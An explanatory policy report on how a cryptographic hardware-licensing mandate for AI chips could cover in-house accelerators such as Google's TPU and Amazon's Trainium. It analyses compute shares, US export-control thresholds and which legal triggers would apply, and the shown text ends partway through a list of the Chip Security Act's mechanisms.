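# Applying a hardware-licensing mandate to in-house AI chips and new chip designers

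## What a hardware-licensing mandate is, and who designs AI chips

A hardware-licensing mandate is a legal requirement that certain AI chips run at full capacity only while they hold a valid cryptographic licence, which someone outside the data centre must keep renewing. If the renewals stop, the chips slow down or shut off. No country has such a law. Proponents see a mandate as a way to enforce safety rules on the companies that train and run large AI models or, in an emergency, to halt most of the world's AI computing at once.

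The chips in question are accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks, which data centres install by the thousand. Most discussion of licensing them focuses on Nvidia and, to a lesser extent, AMD, which both design merchant chips (chips for sale to other companies). Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also design accelerators, mainly for their own data centres. These in-house chips are ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits, chips built for one kind of work), and at the end of 2025 they supplied roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power, or "compute". How much it matters if a mandate doesn't cover them depends on the mandate's purpose.

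### Two kinds of licence

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed one version in his January 2025 essay *d/acc*. He preferred to regulate AI through legal liability, and offered the hardware scheme as a fallback in case very capable AI is a few years off and liability looks too weak. The scheme was meant to make it possible to cut the compute available worldwide by roughly 90 to 99% for one to two years, to give people time to prepare.

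Under the mandate, makers of industrial-scale AI hardware would add a small trusted chip to their products. Every week that chip would need fresh digital signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute and anyone with the matching public key can check, so nobody outside these bodies could forge the week's permission. The hardware would need all three signatures, so any one of the bodies could stop it by declining to sign.

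The signatures would carry no device number, so the same ones would unlock every covered machine in the world. The three bodies would therefore have no practical way to keep one company's or one army's chips running while the rest stood idle. Buterin added that chips could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain, which would make it hard to give them secretly to a favoured user. An ordinary legal order to shut down can apply to some users and not others, and Buterin expected any such order to include exemptions, especially for militaries.

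Buterin's scheme would exempt consumer hardware. Its target of 90 to 99% leaves some slack, which he wanted to use to avoid putting kill switches in laptops. He also thought that having to go online every week for a signature would create pressure against extending the scheme to consumers. He called the scheme a stopgap, since what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later.

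People who work on chip security usually describe a more selective mechanism called offline licensing. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, define the licence as a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computational work. A meter on the chip measures that work in arithmetic operations, bytes moved to memory, energy or clock cycles. Once the chip has used up its allowance, a throttle turns it off or slows it until the operator loads another licence. The issuer signs each licence, and the chip checks the signature against a public key in memory that nobody can rewrite. The licence also specifies the one device it is for and has a serial number that the chip compares with the last one it accepted, so the operator cannot copy a licence to a second chip or use it twice. Intel already sells a related product, Intel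 On Demand, under which customers buy licences that unlock functions of a chip they own.

Both schemes need a licensing block, which is the circuits and firmware that check for a licence and restrict the chip when the licence is missing. An issuer of offline licences can refuse a suspected smuggler and supply everybody else, while Buterin's three bodies can only stop everyone or no one. Chips on weekly signatures would all stop within about a week. Chips on offline licences would run until each had used up its allowance, so the delay would depend on how much use the last licences allowed.

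### How a custom chip gets made

Someone has to put the licensing block into the chip, and several companies help design a custom accelerator. Google's TPU (tensor processing unit) is the largest example. Google sets the high-level architecture, which covers what the arithmetic units do, how much memory they can reach and how chips communicate with each other. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, Broadcom then handles the physical design and the supply logistics, including the orders to TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry. Broadcom is acting here as a design-service firm, which turns an architecture into something a factory can make. The design is therefore split between Google and Broadcom, and it may include ready-made blocks that one of them licensed from a third company.

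*How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the standard process for handing a chip design to the factory. The foundry supplies a process design kit, a rulebook for what its machines can produce. The designers send back files that describe the chip's geometry in detail. These files are used to make photomasks, which work like stencils, and the foundry uses the masks to print the pattern onto silicon wafers in several hundred steps. TSMC then holds the layout and the wafers, but it does not need Google's architecture documents to make the chip, and the layout comes without an explanation of what each group of transistors is for.

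Next, a packager cuts the wafer into dies, tests them, and joins the good ones to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which memory manufacturers supply. TSMC joins them for TPUs using its own packaging process, while other chips go to independent packaging firms. Google then buys the finished TPUs from Broadcom and installs them in its data centres. Epoch AI estimates the price at about $12,000 for a seventh-generation TPU.

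A chip's first boot code usually sits in read-only memory, so it is part of the layout and goes through the foundry with the rest of the design. The remaining firmware is loaded onto the finished board and can be updated later. For an in-house chip, the company that runs the data centre normally loads and updates this firmware, so Google would control most of the code that determines whether a TPU enforces the licence requirement.

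Amazon does more of the work itself. It bought the chip designer Annapurna Labs, which develops its Trainium accelerators. It still uses Marvell and Alchip as outside design partners, reportedly on terms much less lucrative for them than Broadcom's are for the TPU. Few companies do this kind of work for others. Li Jia's *摩根大通：定制芯片2027年出货占比将超GPU，博通TPU“供应链隐身”不代表订单存疑* (2026) reports JPMorgan forecasts that give Broadcom and Marvell about 90% of the custom AI chip market between them. Both would therefore suit a regulator looking for companies that see many designers' chips.

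Nvidia's GPUs are merchant chips, meaning that Nvidia sells them to other companies. Nvidia designs the GPU, orders it from TSMC and writes the firmware. The buyer often gets it indirectly because, as Epoch AI notes, much of Nvidia's hardware passes through server manufacturers and distributors. The chip changes hands at least once between the company that designed it and the company that will run it, and those two companies have different interests. Nvidia could ship GPUs that its customers are unable to unlock. Google designs, programs and owns its TPUs, so a licensing block in a TPU would have to be one that Google itself could not unlock.

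### Shares of sales and shares of ownership

Epoch AI's estimates from early 2026 are the best public starting point. They count chips in H100-equivalents, a unit that compares each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations with that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024 (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Sales*). A seventh-generation TPU counts as about 2.3 H100s. The unit is based on chips' specifications, but real performance also depends on memory and software. By this measure, Nvidia's chips made up over 60% of total AI computing capacity in January 2026, and Google's and Amazon's made up most of the rest, according to *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026), a summary of Epoch's work.

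Those figures sort compute by who designed and sold the chip, and sorting it by who owns the chip gives a different picture. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, equal to some 5 million H100s. TPUs provide almost 4 million of that (Epoch's range is 3.1 to 4.5 million), and most of the rest comes from chips Google bought from Nvidia. Microsoft is a very large owner but a minor designer, and Epoch excludes the chips Microsoft and Meta designed because there are so few of them. Ownership is also more concentrated than the designer figures suggest. By Epoch's count, five American hyperscalers, the companies with the very largest data centres (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

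For a hardware mandate, the designer's share of compute matters most, because the licensing block is added at the design stage. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, which would make TPUs about 20% of the total. Amazon said in February 2026 that it had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips in place. If one and a half of these equal an H100, they add nearly 5%. Chinese designs, mostly Huawei's, add a few percentage points at most, because Chinese customers own only a little over 5% of world compute and some of that runs on Nvidia chips. If Nvidia's share is over 60%, all other designers, including AMD, have under 40%. So a rule that covered only Nvidia and AMD would have missed at least a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and possibly more than a third.

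Custom chips make up a growing share of AI chip shipments. DIGITIMES's *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026), which the Taiwanese technology publisher released in October, forecasts that companies will ship 26.0 million of these accelerators in 2027. It forecasts that 15.3 million of them, or 59%, will be custom chips, which would outnumber GPUs for the first time. Nvidia's share is forecast to fall to 35.1% and Google's to rise to 30.9%. The growth rates in the same forecast imply that custom chips already make up about 46% of 2026 shipments, while JPMorgan puts the figure at 41%. DIGITIMES's *2027年全球AI伺服器出貨將達465萬台 Google TPU伺服器佔比將破4成 超越NVIDIA* (2026), released in late November, forecasts that Google's TPU servers will make up more than 40% of all AI servers shipped in 2027, a larger share than Nvidia's.

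These newer numbers count chips or servers and don't measure compute directly. A Trainium2 has about two thirds of an H100's rated speed, and Nvidia's current products are far faster than an H100. If the average custom chip in 2027 had half the computing power of the average GPU, 59% of the chips would supply about 42% of the new compute. If the two were equally powerful, the share would be 59%. The forecasts also cover only one year's shipments. The installed stock changes more slowly, though with growth this fast it doesn't lag by much.

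The companies that use AI chips are not always the ones that design or own them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent from cloud companies. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Anthropic about 1.2 million. OpenAI's came mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, which all relied mostly on Nvidia. Anthropic's came from Google and Amazon. A shutdown that reached only merchant chips would have stopped most of OpenAI's work but left Google DeepMind, and probably Anthropic, with much of their capacity.

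### Why a pause tolerates so few gaps

Suppose that 35% of the world's AI compute has no licensing block, and the signing bodies withhold their signatures. Even if nobody cheats and every covered chip stops, total compute falls by only 65%, because the other 35% never needed a signature. In general, if a share *u* of compute is uncovered, the largest possible cut is 1 − *u*. A cut in Buterin's range of 90–99% requires *u* to be between 1% and 10%, and that share also has to include consumer hardware, smuggled chips and chips with broken locks.

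AI compute grows exponentially, so a cut can be measured by how many months of growth it undoes. Epoch estimates that the world total doubles every seven months. At that rate, a 65% cut undoes about 11 months of growth, and a 90% cut undoes about 23.

| Uncovered share of compute | Largest possible cut | Growth undone |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | about 47 months |
| 10% | 90% | about 23 months |
| 25% | 75% | 14 months |
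| 35% | 65% | about 11 months |
| 59% | 41% | about 5 months |

If the mandate doesn't cover 35% of the world's compute, a pause would leave the world with as much usable compute as it had less than a year earlier. If the uncovered compute kept doubling every seven months, after about eleven months it would equal the world's total on the day the pause began. A pause meant to last one to two years would therefore stop keeping compute below its starting level before the pause was due to end.

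The same calculation applies to AI chips already in service. They have no licensing block, whoever designed them, and nobody can add new circuits to a finished chip. If every chip made from some date onward were covered and growth continued at its present rate, the older chips would take about 23 months to shrink to 10% of the total and almost four years to reach 1%. Even a mandate that covered every designer could not deliver what Buterin had in mind sooner than that.

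An export control can work with much larger gaps in coverage than a pause can. The American controls on AI chips aim to keep advanced accelerators out of particular countries, chiefly China, and they succeed to the extent that buyers there get fewer than they wanted. Running TPUs without licensing blocks in an American data centre does not weaken such a control unless a barred customer rents time on them. Each chip the control stops is a gain, even if others get through. Under a pause, the uncovered chips are exactly the ones that keep running, whichever country they are in.

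Leaving some chips uncovered would also undermine the agreement behind an all-or-nothing halt. Buterin criticized export controls for trusting one's own side and not the other, and wanted limits that bind everybody equally. In the 35% example, with TPUs at 20% of the original total, Google's in-house chips would make up 57% of the AI compute still running. Companies that depend on Nvidia would have good reason to fight a law that could give a competitor that share, and governments without a domestic chip industry would have reason to stay out of the agreement.

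Nearly all the uncovered compute outside China belongs to two American companies, Google and Amazon, so the US government could stop it without hardware licensing by ordering them to switch it off. That might be enough for a pause within the United States. It would do less for an international pause, since other countries would have to trust the US government to give the order, enforce it, and make no exception for its own military.

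## Which chips would count

The licensing block has to be part of a chip's design, so a mandate needs a definition that designers can apply years ahead. Officials can tighten an export rule after a chip goes on sale and still stop the next shipment, but a tighter mandate would not affect chips already built unless the government also banned their use.

The mandate could define covered chips by company or product name, by a performance threshold, or by physical features such as transistor count. American export controls on AI chips have used all three since 2022.

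### Names, speeds and physical features

A list of company names is the easiest definition to write. In October 2023 the US added 13 Chinese companies involved in developing advanced chips to its list of restricted firms (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The Bureau (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has since seen persistent efforts to evade them through intermediaries and shell companies.

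A mandate that named Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would cover nearly all the AI compute outside China today. It would miss OpenAI, which announced in October 2025 that it was designing an accelerator with Broadcom, until someone amended the list. A listed company could also move its chip team into a new subsidiary to avoid the mandate. At the same time, the mandate would cover too much, including Nvidia's gaming cards and Google's phone processors. Naming products instead of companies would avoid covering those chips, but the list would need a new entry for each new generation.

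A performance threshold applies to every designer, including ones the regulator has never heard of. It misses chips just below the threshold and chips whose designers understate their speed. It also covers some fast chips meant for graphics or scientific simulation, because they do much of the same arithmetic as AI chips.

Physical features are harder to lie about. In 2023 BIS told foundries to be suspicious of any order for a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. By January 2025 it had concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also reach its performance threshold. It therefore told foundries and packagers to presume that advanced logic chips, roughly those made on a 16/14-nanometre or newer process, are controlled AI chips. One way to rebut the presumption is for the foundry or an approved packager to attest that the finished package has fewer than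 30 billion transistors. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. BIS preferred these features because a foundry knows which process it is using but can struggle to work out a chip's performance from the design file.

Transistor count and high-bandwidth memory are only a rough guide to a chip's performance. The first chip from Groq, a startup that makes hardware for running trained models, has 26.8 billion transistors and no high-bandwidth memory, yet it exceeds the performance threshold. Apple's M1 Ultra, a desktop processor from 2022, has 114 billion transistors and falls far below the threshold.

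### How 3A090 measures a chip

The performance threshold is in an entry of the US export control list called 3A090. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

Most of a neural network's computation consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of these combined steps, in trillions, that the chip can do each second. The factor of 2 is included because datasheets count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied, or of the larger one if their sizes differ.

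A datasheet's figure for trillions of operations per second (TOPS, or teraflops for numbers with a decimal point) already includes the factor of 2, so TPP is usually that figure times the bit length. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 600 × 8 = 4,800, and so does a chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. Many chips can also skip multiplications by zero, and their datasheets list a higher "sparse" speed, but the rule uses the "dense" speed. If a chip has several processing units, their scores are added together.

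The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the logic dies. Only dies with non-planar transistors count, meaning the three-dimensional kind found in modern processors. BIS combines the two measures in two tiers:

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
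| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The density tests make it harder to escape the controls by splitting a fast chip into slower ones. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,830 on a die of 814 square millimetres, a density of 19.4. If Nvidia cut the design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, which is below 4,800, but 3A090.a would still cover them because their density would still be 19.4. If it cut the design into ten, each would have a TPP of about 1,583, and the entry would cover none of them because it excludes chips under 1,600 at any density.

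A note to the entry lists the kinds of chip it covers, including tensor processing units and application-specific integrated circuits as well as graphics processors, neural processors and reprogrammable chips. The definition therefore already covers in-house designs, and a legislature wouldn't need a new one to include chips from designers other than Nvidia and AMD.

The thresholds date from October 2023, when the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced an earlier test with the present two tiers. Later amendments have mostly concerned who needs a licence and what factories must presume. The latest, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. The bureau's summary lists new licence requirements for data centres and for certain countries, narrower ways for factories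 to rebut the presumption, and the repeal of an unenforced worldwide licensing scheme, but no change to the TPP or density thresholds.

### Custom chips against the threshold

The table applies the formula to the dense 8-bit speeds that five designers have published.

| Chip | Trillions of 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Compared with 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU, seventh generation | 4,614 | 4,614 × 8 = 36,912 | 7.7 times |
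| Amazon Trainium3 | 2,520 | 2,520 × 8 = 20,160 | 4.2 times |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | over 5,000 | over 5,000 × 8 = 40,000 | over 8.3 times |
| Meta MTIA, second generation | 354 | 354 × 8 = 2,832 | 0.6 times |
| Groq LPU, first generation | 750 | 750 × 8 = 6,000 | 1.25 times |

Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's chips are so far above the 4,800 TPP threshold that they would still count after small changes to the threshold or to their designs. Groq's chip passes only because the rule uses a chip's highest TPP across bit lengths. At 16 bits it does 188 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of about 3,000. That score alone would still put the chip in the lower tier, 3A090.b, given its die area of roughly 725 square millimetres.

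Meta's chip scores 2,832, below the 4,800 threshold, but its die is only 421 square millimetres. Its performance density is 2,832 ÷ 421 = 6.7, above the 5.92 limit, so it falls under 3A090.a as well. Meta published these figures in 2024 and has since announced faster chips. A simplified mandate that kept the 4,800 threshold but dropped the density test would not have covered this chip, which Meta used in its data centres to rank content and advertisements.

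All of these calculations depend on the designers' own figures. Under 3A090, a chip's speed is its theoretical maximum, which is presumed to be the highest value the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. Nvidia has a strong incentive to advertise high speeds. A company that designs chips for its own use doesn't need to advertise them, and a mandate would give it a reason to publish low figures or none.

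A regulator could instead calculate the speed from the chip's design, using the number of multiply-accumulate units and the clock speed. Google's first TPU had 65,536 of these units running at 700 megahertz, which gives about 46 trillion multiply-accumulates per second and a TPP of 2 × 46 × 8, or roughly 730. The owner of an in-house chip can set the clock speed in firmware, so the definition should use the fastest speed the silicon can sustain and ignore any limit the owner could later remove.

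### Hard cases

3A090 makes no exception for chips that only run trained models (inference). That is the right result for a pause, since a halt on AI computing would have to stop models from running as well as from being trained. But TPP is a poor measure of a chip's usefulness for inference. A language model produces text one piece at a time, and the chip has to read much of the model from memory for each piece, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed.

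Several small dies in one package count together, because the formula adds up every processing unit on the integrated circuit and the density calculation covers all the logic dies. BIS worried that customers would order dies just under the transistor limit from a foundry and have another company join them into a controlled product. Small chips in separate packages on the same circuit board are a harder problem. Ansari's engineering review, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), notes that export controls rest on the assumption that restricted buyers can be stopped from combining slower chips, but don't themselves provide a way to stop them. A hyperscaler that designs its own chips, boards and networks is unusually well placed to build a machine this way, although it would pay for the extra packages and lose some speed in the links between them.

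One answer is to add up the TPP of a whole facility. The November 2026 export rule does this for data centres that serve companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the rule requires a licence above 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H100s or 325 seventh-generation TPUs, and treats data centres that work together as a single data centre. The rule counts only chips that are already controlled. A mandate could also count smaller chips, and about 7,500 chips with a TPP just under 1,600 each would reach the same total.

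Wafer-scale chips, which use most of a silicon wafer as a single processor, are easy to classify by speed, but a definition based on density alone could miss them. Cerebras advertises 125,000 teraflops at 16 bits for its third-generation chip. Even if its dense speed were only an eighth of that, its TPP would be 250,000. But because the chip covers more than 46,000 square millimetres, its density at that speed would be about 5.4, below the 5.92 limit.

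Reprogrammable chips are on the 3A090 list, but even the fastest ones tend to have low TPP scores. Intel's Stratix 10 NX, which it designed for AI work, does 143 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 1,144. The user decides what circuit such a chip contains, so a regulator would have to judge it by the fastest design anyone could load.

If a mandate exempted all consumer hardware, as Buterin proposed, anyone who wanted unlicensed compute could fill a data centre with gaming cards. Three Nvidia RTX 4090s, each with a TPP of about 5,285, match an H100 in raw arithmetic. A TPP ceiling on the exemption would limit how much each card could contribute. 3A090 has such a ceiling and exempts chips that are not "designed or marketed" for data centres only if their TPP is below 4,800. The 4090 therefore remained covered by the entry, though with an easier route to permission, and Nvidia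 made a slightly slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,707.

The phrase "designed or marketed" fits in-house chips awkwardly. Nobody markets Meta's accelerators, so whether they count depends on what Meta designed them for. That is obvious today, but it would be less obvious for a chip that a company said it had designed for cars or robots and then installed in its own data centres. A regulator could check a merchant chip's sales literature, but the evidence for an in-house chip would be internal documents that the company controls. Changing the phrase to "designed, marketed or used" would remove most of the problem, because a regulator can check where a chip is running.

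### Chips designed to fit under the thresholds

The controls began with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which originally covered a chip only if it reached the equivalent of 4,800 TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Within about a month, Nvidia announced the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed but a link of 400 gigabytes per second. It then made the H800 by cutting the H100's link from 900 gigabytes per second to 400.

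These chips remained very useful. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. BIS learned that some uncontrolled chips could train models nearly as well as controlled ones, and in October 2023 it dropped the link-speed condition and added the density tests, which brought both chips under the controls.

Nvidia's next design for China, the H20, came in just under the new limits, with a TPP of 2,368 against 2,400 and a density of about 2.9 against 3.2. Nvidia achieved this by leaving most of the arithmetic units on an H100-sized die switched off, since unused silicon still counts as die area. It also gave the H20 faster memory than the original H100, at 4,000 gigabytes per second against 3,350. The H20 had 15% of the H100's TPP but was an excellent chip for inference.

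In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to export to China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory or link speed. Within months the government reversed course and said it would grant licences. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) went further and agreed to consider exports to China case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Those limits are just above the specifications of AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. The new limits seem to have been chosen to fit chips already on the market, whereas Nvidia had designed its chips to fit the earlier limits.

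### Adding memory and link speed

A bill in Congress would write the lesson of the H20 into the definition. Senators Banks, Warren and colleagues (2026), in *AI OVERWATCH Act*, would restrict exports of AI chips to China and several other countries, and Representative Mast (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered the same chip definitions in the House in June. They cover everything that meets the 3A090 performance tests, and add any chip with at least one of the following:

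- memory (DRAM) bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more
- interconnect bandwidth of 1,100 gigabytes per second or more
- a combined total of 1,700 gigabytes per second or more

The H20 is below every performance limit, but its memory bandwidth is almost three times the first of these figures. The October 2022 rule covered only chips with both fast arithmetic and a fast link, so Nvidia could avoid it by weakening either. The AI OVERWATCH tests cover any chip that exceeds even one limit, so a designer would have to weaken the chip on every measure, which makes it much less worth buying.

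The mandate would still not cover some chips. Nvidia's L20, another product it made for China after the 2023 rules, has a TPP of about 1,910, a density of 3.14 and memory bandwidth of 864 gigabytes per second. These figures are under all the numerical limits, yet about eight L20s equal one H100 in raw arithmetic. The memory test also counts only DRAM, the usual kind of main memory. Chips from Groq and Cerebras keep a model's data in on-chip SRAM, which is far faster. Their current chips exceed the TPP limit, but a slower chip with the same kind of memory could stay under all the limits and still be good at inference.

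The interconnect test may cover the wrong chips. Switch chips, which direct traffic between servers, can handle several thousand gigabytes per second, are designed for data centres, and contain small processors. A literal reading of the definition could include them, since its exception for central processors and similar chips doesn't clearly apply.

Mast also exempts every chip not designed or marketed for data centres, however fast it is. The RTX 4090, which 3A090 controls, would be outside the definition. The text also sets up a "restricted" class of chips that nobody could export to China at all. Chips below the highest performance limits belong to that class only if they were "first marketed for sale after January 1, 2026". A new Google chip with the speed and die size of an H100 would therefore be restricted if Google offered it for sale, but covered and not restricted if Google only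 ever used it itself. That makes some sense in an export law, because a chip that never leaves its designer poses less risk, but a mandate that copied the wording would be most lenient towards in-house chips.

The definition also covers chips that are "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to those in 3A090. This clause would probably cover the L20, and it is the hardest part of the definition to design around. It is also vague, so a startup could spend years on a chip without knowing whether a regulator would consider it similar enough. A mandate with this wording would need to give designers a way to get a binding answer before manufacture.

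### Resisting redesign, and updating the definition

The most robust definition would start from physical features and use performance to grant exemptions. Any large chip made on an advanced process, or any chip with high-bandwidth memory, would need a licensing block unless its designer showed that it was slow by every measure, including arithmetic, memory and links. BIS's rule for factories already works roughly this way. It puts the burden of proof on the company that knows the design, so a designer who hides a chip's performance gets no exemption. The definition would still need a separate performance test to catch chips like Groq's, which are fast but don't meet the physical criteria, and a limit on whole facilities to cover large numbers of small chips.

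Such a definition would cover many harmless chips at first. Apple, for example, would have to apply for an exemption for a desktop processor. That is a burden, but it is easier to correct than leaving out a chip that should be covered, because a regulator can exempt a chip at any time, while nobody can add a licensing block once the chip is made.

A late correction could leave a large share of the world's AI compute outside the mandate. After the export controls took effect, Nvidia needed about a month to announce the A800, and BIS needed a year to close the gap. If the world's AI compute doubles every seven months, as Epoch AI estimates, it grows about 3.3-fold in a year, so 70% of the stock at the end of that year is new. If half of the new compute came from chips designed to escape a mandate, a year's delay would leave 35% of the total uncovered. Nvidia made its redesigned chips for a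 single market, but a mandate would create demand for such chips from every buyer who disliked the licence.

Congress would be too slow to update the figures itself, and AI OVERWATCH would let BIS do so under tight conditions. BIS could not tighten or loosen them until two years after the Commerce Department had sent Congress a national AI strategy. After that, either kind of change would need a majority vote of a committee of several agencies and at least 30 days' notice to Congress, and it could not harm national security.

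BIS acts much faster on its own. It released its November 2026 rule only days before the rule took effect and invited comments afterwards. But it can loosen the rules just as quickly, as it did in January, and it doesn't always decide for itself. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule.

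A mandate could make it easier to add chips to the definition than to remove them. A technical agency could add chips on its own authority, with enough notice for designs that were already close to manufacture. Removing a whole class of chips, or raising a threshold, would need the approval of the legislature or, under an international agreement, of the other parties. The agency could still exempt individual chips, provided it published the measurements behind each exemption. Otherwise one government could exempt its own companies' chips by changing a number, and the other parties could not tell whether the change was justified.

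## When a chip is never sold or exported

A mandate also has to specify which event triggers the duty to comply. American chip rules mostly use export, because they grew out of laws about what may leave the country. An export trigger works for a chip that Nvidia ships to a buyer in Singapore. But Google can install a TPU in Iowa, run it for several years and scrap it there without exporting it.

Sale would also be an unreliable trigger. Broadcom sells finished TPUs to Google, but only because Google has chosen to buy them that way. A company that ordered its own design directly from TSMC would be paying for manufacturing, and could argue that nobody had sold it a chip. Importing a chip, ordering it from a foundry, and running it in a data centre are all harder to avoid.

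### One TPU under four triggers

Suppose TSMC makes a TPU in Taiwan and the chip goes to Google in the United States. Google may then use it there, move it to a Google site abroad, rent it out through its cloud or sell it to another company.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 defines an export as a shipment out of the United States. A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. None of these requires a sale. The TPU's trip from Taiwan to Iowa doesn't fit any of the three definitions, because it ends in the United States. If Google later moves the TPU to its own data centre in Singapore, it has exported the chip, even though the owner is the same. Renting the TPU to a customer moves no hardware, so it isn't an export of the chip. A sale to an American company that keeps the chip in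 the country isn't an export either.

An import trigger would require the TPU to have its licensing block by the time it reached US customs. American emissions law similarly bars the import of a new car without a certificate of conformity, with few exceptions. The rule would cover the TPU in Iowa whether Google used it, rented it out or sold it. It would not cover a TPU that went straight from Taiwan to Singapore, or any chip made and packaged inside the United States. Customs officers also couldn't inspect the circuits of a chip inside a server, so they would have to rely on a certificate issued earlier.

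A mandate triggered by the foundry order would apply before the chip existed. TSMC could not accept an order unless the design included a licensing block, regardless of the chip's destination or owner. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) is a partial precedent, because it required foundries and packagers to find out what they are making and for whom. But those duties rest on export law, which does not treat a shipment from Taiwan to Iowa as an export. The US would probably need a new statute to make TSMC refuse an order from Google, and it would need Taiwan's help to enforce it. The US would have no comparable leverage over Chinese foundries.

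Finally, a law could forbid anyone to run a covered chip without a valid licence. Only this option, of the four, could apply to chips already in service, since the government could order operators to register or retire them. It would cover Google's own use and its cloud business, and if Google sold the chip, the buyer would need the licence instead. To cover the TPU in Singapore, the US would need either a matching law there or a rule on what American companies may do overseas. Inspectors would also have to find the data centres and get inside them.

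| What happens to the TPU | Export | Import to the US | Foundry order | Operation in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google uses it in the US | Misses it | Covers it | Covers it | Covers it |
| Google moves it from the US to its own site abroad | Covers it | Covers it on first arrival | Covers it | Misses it after the move |
| TSMC's output goes straight to a Google site abroad | Covers it as a re-export | Misses it | Covers it | Misses it |
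| Google rents it out from a US data centre | Misses it | Covers it | Covers it | Covers it |
| Google sells it to a company in the US | Misses it | Covers it | Covers it | Covers it, and the buyer has the duty |

The foundry order would cover the most new chips, provided that the governments of countries with advanced foundries cooperate. An operation rule would also cover older chips and give inspectors a reason to look inside data centres. A mandate would work best with both, because the foundry order would put the block in the chip and the operation rule would make it illegal to run a chip with a disabled block.

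### How close current rules come to regulating operation

The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule on remote access comes closest to an operation trigger. It requires a licence for data centres that serve companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster explain that a data centre abroad that bought chips for permitted work needs a licence if it later starts supplying such a customer with compute above the limit. This applies even if the company now holding the chips had no part in the original export.

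Data centres that were already doing this have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The penalty is the loss of future shipments, so the rule still depends on controlling the movement of chips. That penalty would put little pressure on an operator that didn't expect to need more American hardware. Morrison Foerster also considers BIS's claims about the legality of earlier remote access contestable.

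A TPU that stays in Iowa is outside this control, even if a Chinese company rents it, because nobody has exported it. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). But companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. Google could therefore move TPUs to its own site in Singapore without a licence under that part of the rule, while selling them to a Singaporean company would require one.

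The rule also exempts compute for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank posts or products. A licensing mandate could not safely copy that exemption, because an operator could describe its chips as recommendation hardware and later load a different model onto them. An inspector looking at the hardware would see no change.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act is the most developed American bill on security mechanisms for AI chips. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025 to catch smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026. In June, Huizenga (2026) proposed adding a slightly different text to the annual defence bill through another *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*.

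The June text covers products under 3A090 and under 4A090, the entry for computers and boards that contain such chips. It also covers related entries for products with encryption, and it has the same catch-all as Mast's amendment for similar items. It excludes central processors, network switch chips, and anything not designed or marketed for data centres. An in-house TPU easily fits this definition.

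The duty begins when somebody exports, re-exports or transfers a covered product to or within a foreign country. By then the product must have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted it. The name suggests circuitry, but the bill allows four kinds of mechanism:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
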